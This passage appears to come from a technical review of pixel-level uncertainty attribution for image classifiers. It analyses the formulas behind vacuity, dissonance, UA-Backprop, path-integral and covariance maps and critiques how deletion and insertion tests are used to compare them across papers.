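| Random labels, then removal of a class | Ratio below 0.3 for random labels, and vacuity rises for the removed class | Stop testing two separate maps, and test at most one map of overall uncertainty |

On the published evidence, standard evidential deep learning fails the data check, and its result on unfamiliar images depends on the dataset and the baseline. If it passes on unfamiliar images, a vacuity map is still worth testing, but only for the narrower claim that it marks what makes an image look unfamiliar to this network. On ImageNet, where it fails, even a perfect map would explain a score that doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar images.

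## Working out what the map's formula can and cannot show

A tester can rule out some claims about an uncertainty map without running the network. The tester writes down the formula for a single pixel, puts in values for cases where the right answer is obvious, such as an empty background, and checks the result. It also helps to replace the saliency maps in the formula with random numbers. A property that the map still has after this replacement is not evidence that the map is right.

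### The vacuity map is a saliency map in reverse

Jeong and colleagues call their pair of heatmaps the Uncertainty Activation Map. Both the vacuity map and the dissonance map start from an ordinary saliency map for each class. The method rescales each saliency map to run from 0 to 1. Write $G_k(p)$ for the rescaled value of class $k$ at pixel $p$. The vacuity map multiplies each value by the belief mass of its class, adds up the results and subtracts the total from 1:

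$$u(p) = 1 - \sum_{k} b_k\,G_k(p)$$

In the cat photo from CIFAR-10, the beliefs are 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog. A pixel with full attribution to both classes scores 1 − 0.35 − 0.37 = 0.28, which is the vacuity of the whole image, so no pixel can score lower than the image. A pixel with full attribution to cat and none to dog scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, even though it is among the best evidence for cat in the photo. A pixel with no attribution to either class scores 1, the maximum.

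The formula can make irrelevant background look like missing evidence. Suppose a dog is photographed against an empty sky, with a grey box covering its muzzle. If neither the box nor the sky gets any attribution, both have a vacuity of 1, even though only the box hides part of the dog. Evidence is missing from a region only if it could have been there, and the formula has no term for that possibility.

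The problem remains when the network is confident. With a belief of 0.99 in one class, the image's vacuity is at most 0.01, but pixels without attribution still get a value close to 1. Jeong and colleagues normalise their heatmaps to a range of 0 to 1 for display. If they do this using each map's own lowest and highest values, the displayed map may no longer reflect the network's confidence. When only one class contributes, the values of $1 - bG(p)$ run from $1 - b$ to 1, and rescaling them gives $1 - G(p)$ whatever the belief $b$ is. An image with a belief of 0.99 and one with a belief of 0.30 would then look equally uncertain.

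When one class holds nearly all the belief, the vacuity ranking is the belief ranking reversed. Let $b_1$ be the belief in the leading class and $r$ the belief in all other classes together. For any two pixels $p$ and $q$,

$$u(q) - u(p) = b_1\,[G_1(p) - G_1(q)] + \sum_{k \geq 2} b_k\,[G_k(p) - G_k(q)]$$

The last sum can't fall below $-r$. So if $p$ scores higher than $q$ on the leading class's saliency map by more than $r/b_1$, $p$ must have the lower vacuity. With $b_1 = 0.95$ and $r = 0.02$, a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough, so ranking pixels by vacuity nearly reverses their ranking by saliency. In the cat photo, the difference would have to exceed 0.95, so the second class can still change the order of most pixels.

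Jeong and colleagues show a belief map next to the vacuity map. The belief map is the saliency map of the class with the highest belief, so on images with one dominant class, the two heatmaps are the same map in opposite colours. This affects their deletion test, because they ran it on the correctly classified images with the highest belief.

Two of the paper's arguments for the vacuity map also follow from the formula alone. Vacuity and the class beliefs add up to 1 at every pixel because the formula defines vacuity as 1 minus the sum of the beliefs. Jeong and colleagues present this as validating the map's consistency with the underlying theory, but it would hold even if the saliency maps were random noise. They also hypothesize that strong positive attribution should go with low vacuity. The formula guarantees this for the saliency maps it uses. For a different saliency method, the correlation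 only measures how well the two methods agree.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their discussion. The beliefs come from the whole image, and the map only spreads them over the pixels. In their example, a dog's face alone might yield a belief of 0.9 and its partly hidden body 0.3. The formula can't recover these two numbers because the network never evaluated the face and the body separately. Jeong and colleagues suggest cutting the image into 50 to 100 segments and running the network on each, which would be slower but measure something about each region.

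### What FullGrad's completeness covers

Jeong and colleagues chose FullGrad as their saliency method because of its completeness, the property that the parts add up to the whole. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove an exact decomposition for ReLU networks, the common type whose units pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero:

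$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for one class, $x$ is the image, and $b$ stands for the biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. The gradients $\nabla_x f$ and $\nabla_b f$ measure how much the output changes with each pixel and each bias. The two terms sum exactly to the output.

The heatmap doesn't have this property. To make it, FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales the result for each part of the network to a range of 0 to 1, and adds everything up. Suppose two pixels contribute +3 and −1 to an output of 2. Their absolute values add up to 4, and after rescaling they become 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret say that the heatmap is approximate. Wang and colleagues list FullGrad as complete in an appendix table, which is true of the gradients, but in the main text they count it among the methods that fail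 to attribute the uncertainty fully, which is true of the heatmap.

Even a complete FullGrad map would add up to the output for one class, not to vacuity or dissonance. It's also unclear how closely Jeong and colleagues followed FullGrad. They describe weighting the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by averaged gradients and keeping the positive part, as the older Grad-CAM method does, but add that their version includes bias gradients from the whole network. A tester would have to read the code to know which formula to audit.

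### The dissonance map only finds conflict inside a pixel

For conflicting evidence, the method looks at each pair of classes whose beliefs both exceed 0.1. At every pixel, it multiplies the balance between the two attributions, their average and the average of the two beliefs. With $n$ such pairs, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the map is

$$D(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j} \text{Bal}(G_i, G_j)\;\frac{G_i + G_j}{2}\;\frac{b_i + b_j}{2}$$

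The balance function is the one from the dissonance score, applied here to attributions instead of beliefs. Multiplying it by the average attribution gives $\frac{1}{2}(G_i + G_j - |G_i - G_j|)$, which is just the smaller of the two attributions. With two classes in play, the whole formula reduces to

$$D(p) = \frac{b_i + b_j}{2}\,\min(G_i, G_j)$$

For the cat photo, the average belief is 0.36, and the two maps take these values:

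| Attribution to cat | Attribution to dog | Vacuity map | Dissonance map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

A pixel that moderately supports both cat and dog gets five times the dissonance of one that supports cat strongly and dog slightly. This makes sense if the conflict lies in a single ambiguous feature, such as an ear that could belong to either animal. But evidence can also conflict when one part of an image supports cat and another supports dog. Neither part is ambiguous, so the formula gives both a value near zero.

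The photo of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist is such a case. The network assigns a belief of 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church, for an average of 0.40. Jeong and colleagues report that the parachute attribution concentrates on the parachutist in the upper part of the photo and the church attribution on the statue in the lower part. A pixel on the parachutist with attributions of 0.9 for parachute and 0.1 for church gets a dissonance of 0.04, as does a pixel on the statue with the values reversed. A pixel where both attributions are 0.5 gets 0.20. The dissonance map should therefore be brightest where the two saliency maps overlap and dim on the objects that cause the conflict.

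Jeong and colleagues describe the dissonance heatmap as showing conflict at the two objects, with minimal overlap between the competing interpretations. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which takes the smaller of the two attributions. The saliency maps may overlap more than the description suggests, or stretching the colours for display may have made values near 0.04 look bright. Either way, the heatmap doesn't support the claim that the formula traced the conflict to its two sources. Adding the two attributions would mark both objects, but the result would be close to the belief-weighted sum that the vacuity map already subtracts from 1.

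The map can also be inconsistent with the dissonance score, because the score depends on how evenly belief is divided between the classes, while the map uses only the average belief. If the cat photo had beliefs of 0.61 and 0.11 instead of 0.35 and 0.37, its dissonance would fall from 0.70 to 0.22, but every pixel in the map would keep its value if the saliency maps stayed the same. The threshold of 0.1 causes a worse failure. If a network with ten classes assigns a belief of 0.09 to each, its dissonance is 0.90 because the belief is divided equally, but the map is blank because no class passes the threshold.

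The signs of the contributions also matter. If the saliency maps contain absolute values, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's version, a pixel that counts strongly for cat and equally strongly against dog has high attribution to both classes. The dissonance map would then mark that pixel as a conflict, even though it helps to distinguish cat from dog. Keeping only positive contributions avoids this, and Jeong and colleagues' description suggests that they did so.

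### Why UA-Backprop's completeness proves little

UA-Backprop, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, traces an ensemble's uncertainty back to the pixels in three steps. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so the first step assigns each class its own term. (For epistemic uncertainty, it subtracts the aleatoric term from the total one.) The second step divides each class's share among the network's logits, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities. The third step makes a saliency map for every logit, normalises it so that its pixels add up to 1, and multiplies it by the uncertainty that the logit received. With $M$ ensemble members, the final map is

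$$A(p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i} U_i^m\,N_i^m(p)$$

where $U_i^m$ is the uncertainty assigned to logit $i$ of member $m$, and $N_i^m$ is the normalised saliency map for that logit.

The map satisfies completeness. Each $N_i^m$ adds up to 1 over the pixels, so summing the map leaves only the $U_i^m$. These add up to the uncertainty score for every member, because the second step divides each share in proportions that also add up to 1.

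The proof uses nothing else about the saliency maps. If a tester replaced them all with random positive numbers that add up to 1, the result would still be complete. A map that assigned all the uncertainty to the top left pixel would also be complete. Completeness here only means that the map's values add up to the total uncertainty, however they are distributed across the pixels.

Wang and colleagues themselves note that the first two steps involve no network parameters. Everything the map shows about location comes from ordinary saliency maps for the classes. The uncertainty only determines how much weight each of these maps gets, so it's worth checking whether the weights go to the right classes. The share of class $j$'s uncertainty that goes to logit $i$ is

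$$c_{j \to i} = \frac{\exp\big((\delta_{ij} - p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\delta_{kj} - p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the member assigns to class $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.55 for CIFAR-10.

In the earlier example, where one ensemble member is certain of cat and the other is certain of dog, all the uncertainty comes from those two classes. But with ten classes to choose from, the formula assigns 68% of it to the saliency maps of the other eight. Wang and colleagues used the same temperature for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With that many, no class can pass more than about 6% of its uncertainty to its own logit, so the final map is close to an average of a hundred saliency maps, most of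 them for classes that played no part in the disagreement.

The lower temperature of 0.08 that they used for handwritten digits helps but still sends 40% to the other eight classes in this example. When a member is certain of a class, the formula divides that class's share equally among all ten logits, because the exponents for that share are all zero.

The map can still be useful. Saliency maps for different classes often highlight the same object, so their average may well show the region that matters. But then the map would look much the same whichever classes were in conflict.

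The formula also rules out one of the properties that Wang and colleagues list for the method, that a pixel with no effect on the uncertainty gets an attribution of zero. They normalise the saliency maps with a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so no pixel can get exactly zero. The positive values are deliberate, since Wang and colleagues see uncertainty as the result of imperfections in the input. As a result, the map can't mark a region that reduces uncertainty, such as a clearly visible muzzle on an otherwise blurred dog.

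### Path integrals from a confident version of the image

Perez and colleagues ask how the image differs from a similar one about which the classifier has no doubt. Their method needs a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. It works as follows:

1. Search the compressed space for an image that resembles the original, belongs to the same predicted class and has an entropy close to zero. This is the counterfactual image, $x^0$.
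2. Move in small steps through the compressed space from the counterfactual to a reconstruction of the original, decoding an image at each step. A short straight path then corrects the remaining errors in the reconstruction.
3. At each step, multiply the change in every pixel by the effect of that pixel on the entropy $H$, and add up the products.

If $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 along the path, the attribution of pixel $i$ and the total are

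$$\text{attr}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \text{attr}_i = H(x) - H(x^0)$$

The attributions add up to the image's entropy minus the counterfactual's, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This total nearly equals the image's full entropy only because the counterfactual has almost none. Plain integrated gradients uses the same formula with a straight path, often from a black image. If the black image has an entropy of 2 bits and the photo has 1 bit, the attributions add up to −1 bit. This map explains why the photo is less uncertain than the black image, which probably isn't what the user wanted to know.

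The counterfactual also gives this method a reference for what could have been there, which the vacuity map lacks. For example, a handwritten 9 in white on black might have a gap in its loop that makes it look a little like a 4. The gap is black, like the background. In a counterfactual 9 with a closed loop, the gap is white and the background is still black. Only the gap changes along the path, so it can receive attribution while the background gets none. Integrated gradients from a black image would give both the gap and the background zero attribution, because neither differs from the starting point.

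However, the answer depends on the counterfactual. In the cat photo, the belief in dog is 0.02 higher than the belief in cat, so the method would look for a more convincing dog and mark the features that make the animal less like one. If the belief in cat were slightly higher, the method would look for a more convincing cat and mark the doglike features instead. Both maps could be complete, and a change too small to see could switch the result from one to the other.

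The attributions also depend on the path. Suppose the entropy were the product of two pixel values, and both pixels changed from 0 to 1. A straight path gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5. Changing the first pixel and then the second gives 0 and 1, and the opposite order gives 1 and 0. The attributions add up to 1 on all three paths. Perez and colleagues choose a path through realistic images, which is sensible because the classifier may behave erratically on unrealistic ones, but the attributions still depend on what the autoencoder learned.

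Srinivas and Fleuret give an example where integrated gradients even ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Their function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At the points (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the output is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. But integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the whole path from zero, including the stretch where the second input matters more, so at (1.5, 1.5) it attributes 2.5 to the first input and 3.5 to the second. At (4, 4) it attributes 10 and 6, which is the correct order.

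They prove that this is a general problem. In a region where the network behaves like a single linear function, one would like the map to depend only on that function. But a linear function of $D$ pixels has $D + 1$ parameters, one weight per pixel and a constant, whereas a map has only $D$ values. Some different functions must therefore share a map, and nobody can recover the outputs of both from it. No saliency map can satisfy both this requirement and completeness in general. (Their definition of completeness is looser than a sum: it must be possible to calculate the output from the map and the image.)

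In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. Linear means that the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. For classes of models as flexible as neural networks, they prove that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for example near a given input. This doesn't mean that every such map is useless. The theorem isn't specifically about uncertainty, but it probably carries over, because integrated gradients treats entropy like any other output. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining a concrete task first, because repeatedly evaluating the model can then work better than a complex attribution method.

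Perez and colleagues' map explains entropy, so it can't separate missing from conflicting evidence. The calculus doesn't require entropy, so one could instead make one map for vacuity and another for dissonance. Each map would add up to the difference in its score between the two images. For vacuity, that difference would usually be smaller than the score itself, because the regulariser in evidential training keeps vacuity above zero even on familiar images.

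### Covariance across an ensemble and what its diagonal leaves out

Bley and colleagues explain an ensemble's variance through the covariance of its members' pixel attributions. If $R_i^m$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in member $m$, and $y_m$ is that member's output, then

$$C_{ij} = \text{Cov}_m(R_i^m, R_j^m), \qquad \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} = \text{Var}_m(y_m)$$

The second equation requires each member's attributions to add up to its output. Gradient times input, one of the paper's two attribution methods, guarantees this only for ReLU networks without biases, as the FullGrad decomposition shows. With integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the difference between the member's output for the image and its output for the starting image. The matrix's entries then add up to the variance of those differences, which can be far from the variance of the predictions if the members' outputs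 for the starting image differ.

A matrix with an entry for every pair of pixels is too large to show, so Bley and colleagues reduce it to a heatmap in two ways. One keeps only the diagonal entries $C_{ii}$, which are each pixel's own variance. The other sums each column, which splits every interaction equally between its two pixels.

The predictions of the two members with attributions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have no variance. The column sums are correctly (0, 0), but the diagonal is (1, 1).

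The diagonal can also miss uncertainty. Suppose one member gives each of 100 pixels in a patch an attribution of 0.01, and another gives each of them −0.01. The outputs are 1 and −1, with a variance of 1. But each pixel's own variance is only 0.0001, so the diagonal adds up to 0.01, and the other 99% of the variance is in the interactions. If the members also assign 0.1 and −0.1 to a single pixel outside the patch, that pixel scores 0.01 on the diagonal map, as much as the whole patch. Setting that pixel's attributions to zero would lower the total variance from 1.21 to 1, while setting the patch's to zero would lower it to 0.01.

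The diagonal of the covariance matrix understates broad regions where many pixels act together, and it understates them more at higher image resolutions. This is a problem because objects in photos are usually such regions. A tester can reduce the understatement by summing the attributions within each region before computing the covariance.

Bley and colleagues nevertheless found that the diagonal usually did better than the column sums when they removed features in order of rank. They suggest that interactions are informative only near the original input and become unreliable as more features are removed. They may be right, but they tested on numerical tables with far fewer features than an image has pixels.

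None of the versions distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. If no member uses a region, all the region's entries are zero, whether it is empty sky or a hidden muzzle. If all members predict 50% cat and 50% dog for the same reasons, the map is blank even though the evidence conflicts strongly.

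## Running deletion and insertion tests on uncertainty

A tester can rule out claims with a formula, but has to change a real image to find out whether the marked pixels drive its score. A deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and an insertion test restores them to a blurred or blank image.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed both tests for saliency maps to avoid judging the maps by human expectations. In its example, a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and comparing the map with a box drawn around the car would penalise the map for showing this correctly. A deletion test counts the road as evidence if removing it lowers the probability of "car". Similarly, removing the leash from the dogs-versus-cats photo would show whether the leash raises the entropy.

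The deletion curves for class probability and uncertainty have different shapes, though. The probability of "car" should be near zero once every pixel is gone, so a class probability mostly falls from start to finish. Removing a confusing object may lower an uncertainty score at first, but the score should end high because a blank image gives the classifier no evidence. The best result is usually a dip near the start.

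### The procedure

1. Choose the images before looking at any maps. They should have a high value of the score that the map explains, since an image with almost no uncertainty has nothing to attribute.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their value on the map, and break ties at random. Vacuity maps can have many ties, because every pixel without attribution gets the same value. Software may otherwise remove tied pixels row by row from the top left.
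3. Remove the highest-ranked pixels in small batches, for example 1% of the image at a time, by blurring them or overwriting them with a fill value. For an insertion test, restore batches to a blurred image instead.
4. After each batch, run the model on the changed image and record the score that the map claims to explain.
5. Repeat the process in the opposite order, starting with the lowest-ranked pixels.
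6. Summarise the curve for each image, then average over images and report the spread.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the main advantage of these tests is that they require neither a correct map nor human annotation. The paper also notes that both curves depend on what replaces the missing pixels.

Deletion and insertion can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharply focused maps tend to do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. The starting point matters even more for uncertainty, because a strange starting image adds its own uncertainty.

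### Turning a curve into a number

Perez and colleagues use an uncertainty reduction curve for deletion. If $x^r$ is image $x$ after $r$ removals, $H$ is the entropy and $X$ is the set of test images, the curve after $i$ removals is

$$\text{URC}(i) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\max_{r \leq i}\left[1 - \frac{H(x^r)}{H(x)}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the share of its original entropy that an image has lost. The maximum keeps the largest share so far, so the curve can never fall. A value of 0.30 at the 5% mark means that each image's largest entropy reduction within the first 5% of removal was 30% on average.

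Wang and colleagues use the same formula with epistemic uncertainty in place of entropy. They report the curve's maximum, which is its last value. They also report the area under the curve, but for this they plot the curve falling instead of rising, so a smaller area is better.

For insertion, Perez and colleagues use an entropy information curve. It starts from a blurred image and divides the entropy after each restoration by the entropy of the blurred image:

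$$\text{EIC}(i) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{H(x^i)}{H(x_{\text{blurred}})}$$

Here $x^i$ is the image after $i$ restorations. The tester restores the pixels that lower the entropy most according to the map. If the map is good, the curve drops quickly and leaves a large area above it. This curve therefore tests the opposite end of the map's values from the uncertainty reduction curve. A map could identify the pixels that make an image clear but miss those that make it confusing.

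Another common summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If $f$ is the output that the tester tracks and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ steps, the formula in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (2021) is, for one image,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

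This is the average drop from the starting output. It is negative if the output rises.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) compares removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) with removing the least relevant first (LeRF). Subtracting the LeRF result from the MoRF result gives ΔAOPC, the average gap between the two curves. If the steps cover the whole image, both orders go from the same image to the same blank one. The subtraction cancels some of the damage that any removal would do, and it avoids the running maximum.

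### Five steps by hand

Suppose two maps explain the same image, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The tester removes five batches of pixels for each map and gets these entropies:

| Batches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A: entropy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Map A: reduction | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Map A: best reduction so far | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
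| Map B: entropy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Map B: reduction | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Map B lowers the entropy at every step, while with map A the entropy fluctuates and ends 20% higher than it began. Yet with a running maximum of the reduction, map A scores higher, at 0.40 against 0.35, and has the higher average over the six points, at 0.27 against 0.18. Without the running maximum, map A's average falls to 0.07, while map B's stays at 0.18 because its current reduction is always its best so far.

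The largest reduction across steps tends to grow with the number of steps, even when the reductions are only noise. If the measured reduction were pure noise around zero, independent at each step and with a standard deviation of 0.10, the largest of five would average about 0.12 and the largest of a hundred about 0.25. Two papers could therefore report different scores for equally useless maps because they removed pixels in batches of different sizes.

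There is still a case for the running maximum. A classifier should be highly uncertain about a blank image, so even a perfect map's curve eventually turns upward, and an average over the whole curve would penalise the map for this. Perez and colleagues want to know how much uncertainty a map can remove at best, which a maximum does measure. It is safer, though, to choose the stopping point on one set of images and measure the plain reduction at that point on another. The tester should also plot the raw curve, because the running maximum hides every increase in uncertainty.

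Bley and colleagues don't use the running maximum. On seven tables of numerical data, they removed features from the 100 test examples with the highest ensemble variance and measured the area under the variance curve, where lower is better. Their best method averaged 0.269, compared with 0.482 for a simple gradient method. It probably helps that a removed feature in a table gets a plausible replacement value. Removing every feature leaves an ordinary row, which is usually less uncertain than the high-variance rows they started with. Some of the fall in variance would therefore happen with any map, so only the differences between methods are informative.

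### What removing pixels should do to each score

The score should fall when the tester removes something that causes uncertainty by being there. Conflicting evidence works this way. The CIFAR-10 cat photo has about 12.5 units of evidence for cat and 13.2 for dog, and different removals would change its scores as follows:

| What the removal takes away | Vacuity | Dissonance | Dissonance divided by total belief |
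|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| All the evidence for dog | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the evidence for each animal | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| A region with no evidence | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Removing the evidence on one side ends the conflict and lowers dissonance. But dissonance also falls, from 0.70 to 0.55, when both sides shrink equally, although the remaining evidence is just as contradictory. Almost any damage to the image can cause this second kind of fall. The two cases can be distinguished by dividing dissonance by the total belief, $1 - u$, or by tracking the belief in cat, which rises from 0.35 to 0.56 when the dog evidence is removed and falls to 0.27 when both sides shrink.

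The result also depends on which side's evidence is deleted first. If the beliefs were 0.61 for cat and 0.11 for dog, the dissonance would be 0.22. Removing cat evidence until it matched the dog evidence would double the dissonance to 0.44, and only further removal would lower it. A correct conflict map could therefore fail a deletion test because it ranked the stronger side higher. If it ranked both sides equally, the batches would take pixels from both, as in the third row.

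A better test of a conflict map is to remove one whole region at a time. If the statue in the Statue of Liberty photo supplies all the evidence for church and none for parachute, blurring the statue should lower the dissonance from 0.65 to zero and raise the belief in parachute from 0.47 to about 0.69. Checking this takes one extra run of the network.

Missing evidence is different, because removing pixels can't supply it. If a vacuity map correctly marks the grey box over a dog's muzzle, overwriting the box with another shade of grey won't reveal the muzzle, so the vacuity should stay about the same. A correct vacuity map makes three predictions:

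- Removing the highest-vacuity pixels first leaves vacuity roughly flat until the removal reaches pixels that carry evidence.
- Removing the lowest-vacuity pixels first makes vacuity rise quickly, because these pixels carry the evidence.
- Restoring the hidden content lowers vacuity.

A deletion test can check only the first two, and a map that marks empty sky would pass both. Only the third distinguishes a region where evidence is missing from one where there was never any.

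There are exceptions. A patch of static might reduce the network's evidence for every class, especially if developers trained the network to treat static as unfamiliar. Removing the patch could then lower vacuity, but the map would be showing something unfamiliar in the image rather than a gap. Blurring can also fill small gaps. In the handwritten 9 with a broken loop, it would smear white into the gap from both ends and might partly close it.

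Ensemble scores have the same problem with direction. Schiller and colleagues warn that removing features that cause high uncertainty may introduce new uncertainty instead of reducing it. They tested this on a table of wine measurements, using Monte Carlo dropout, which gets an ensemble from one network by switching off random units on each run. The areas under the uncertainty curves ranged from 1.115 to 1.219 across the maps. If these areas are relative to the starting uncertainty, as the paper's discussion suggests, removing features made the model more uncertain on average for every map.

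Another problem is that their scores on handwritten digits depended far more on the uncertainty method than on the map. All four maps scored between 0.745 and 0.749 with Monte Carlo dropout, but between 0.490 and 0.512 with a variant that switches off random connections instead of units. Deletion scores from different uncertainty methods therefore shouldn't be compared as if they measured only the quality of the maps. The ranking of the maps also varied a lot from image to image, with an average rank correlation of only 0.261.

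### The blurring tests of 2022 and 2023

Perez and colleagues tested about twenty variants of attribution methods on images that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and photos of celebrities' faces. The three tasks for the faces were detecting smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes.

On MNIST, plain integrated gradients removed 50.8% of the entropy at the 5% mark. Starting the path from a confident counterfactual image raised this to 87.2%. The full method, which also follows a path through realistic images, reached 86.6%, so most of the gain on digits came from the starting image. The realistic path helped more on faces. For smiles at the 10% mark, the full method removed 38.9%, compared with 21.5% for a straight path from the counterfactual. For bags under the eyes, even the full method removed only 23.3%.

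Their insertion test hardly separates the methods on MNIST, where the area over the entropy information curve ranged from 0.952 to 0.999 across all of them. LIME, which randomly switches off parts of an image and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.993 on this test but removed only 2.1% of the entropy in the deletion test. Restoring almost any part of a blurred digit's strokes may be enough to make it recognisable.

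Wang and colleagues ran their test on ensembles of five networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used only epistemic uncertainty, because blurring is likely to raise aleatoric uncertainty. They blurred at most 2% or 5% of the pixels and reported medians, since blurring could make some images look unfamiliar.

Their own method, UA-Backprop, had the best average, removing 60.7% of the epistemic uncertainty across the four datasets and both limits. Blur integrated gradients, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one, came next with 58.1%. (Noise probably explains little of this, since a random map removed only about 2% in a version of the test on MNIST.)

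The individual results behind the average vary a lot. UA-Backprop reduced uncertainty the most in only one of the eight comparisons, CIFAR-100 with 2% of the pixels blurred. Blur integrated gradients did best in five, but its poor results on MNIST lowered its average. Wang and colleagues write that UA-Backprop consistently outperforms FullGrad and integrated gradients. It does on average, but FullGrad removed more uncertainty on MNIST at both limits, and integrated gradients removed more on SVHN.

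Three methods appear in both papers under the same names. One is CLUE, which uses a generative model to change an image until the classifier is less uncertain about it and then marks the pixels that changed. Their scores on MNIST at the 5% mark are:

| Method | Perez and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.508 | 0.725 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.515 |

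CLUE removes less than a third of the uncertainty in the first paper and almost seven-eighths in the second. All three scores are higher in the second paper, which suggests that its test is easier. But CLUE also moves from well behind integrated gradients to well ahead of it, so a difference in scale can't be the whole explanation.

The tests differ in at least three ways, including what they measure. Perez and colleagues measured entropy, while Wang and colleagues measured disagreement within an ensemble. A map that shows what makes networks disagree doesn't necessarily show what makes their average prediction uncertain.

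Wang and colleagues used the 100 MNIST images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, whereas Perez and colleagues don't describe selecting for high uncertainty. Selection matters because most MNIST digits are easy to classify, so their starting entropy is often tiny, which makes percentage changes unstable. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 bits counts as a 50% reduction, just like a fall from 1 bit to 0.5.

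Wang and colleagues use "5%" to mean 5% of the pixels, or 39 of the 784 in an MNIST image, while Perez and colleagues use it to mean 5% of the image's information content, which they estimate from the size of the compressed file. These measures can differ because a black background takes up many pixels but very little space in the file.

The papers also used different blur settings and tuned CLUE differently. Because they differ in all these ways at once, the two results don't show which difference mattered most. A claim that one map "removes 87% of the uncertainty" means little without knowing which score, images and axis were used, and figures from separate papers don't belong in one ranking.

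### The activation maps of 2026

Jeong and colleagues ran deletion tests on their belief, vacuity and dissonance maps. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, Imagenette and the Alzheimer's brain scans, with up to 200 correctly classified images per class. For each image they removed pixels in both orders and compared the results. These are the ΔAOPC values for the FullGrad version of the maps:

| Dataset | Belief | Vacuity | Dissonance |
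|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.79 | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| SVHN | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Imagenette | 0.53 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brain scans | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Published average | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| Average of the five rows | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Jeong and colleagues describe the published averages as covering all five datasets, but they match the table only without the brain scans. They report that FullGrad is best for belief, averaging 0.44 against 0.33 for both integrated gradients and SHAP, another common attribution method. With the brain scans included, integrated gradients is best at 0.40, and SHAP and FullGrad both average 0.38. For vacuity, FullGrad has the smallest gap with or without the scans.

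The results are more convincing for belief than for the two uncertainty maps. On every dataset, removing the pixels with the highest belief attribution first did more damage than removing those with the lowest first, often by a wide margin. This shows that the underlying saliency maps contain information about the predicted class.

One reason is that Jeong and colleagues selected the images with the highest belief, which have the least uncertainty to explain. If the top class has a belief of 0.9, vacuity can be at most 0.1 and dissonance at most 0.2. On such images the vacuity ranking is also nearly the reverse of the belief ranking, so a negative vacuity result mostly repeats the positive belief result. It doesn't independently show that the map finds missing evidence.

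Some of the dissonance tests used very few images, because only five MNIST images and 33 brain scans had any dissonance. Of those scans, 21 came from the moderate dementia class and none from the very mild class, which had the highest belief in the scan that the paper uses to illustrate conflict. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the evaluation, but the published average of 0.14 gives the five MNIST images the same weight as each of the larger datasets. CIFAR-10, which the paper doesn't list among the datasets short of dissonant images, has a gap of only 0.08.

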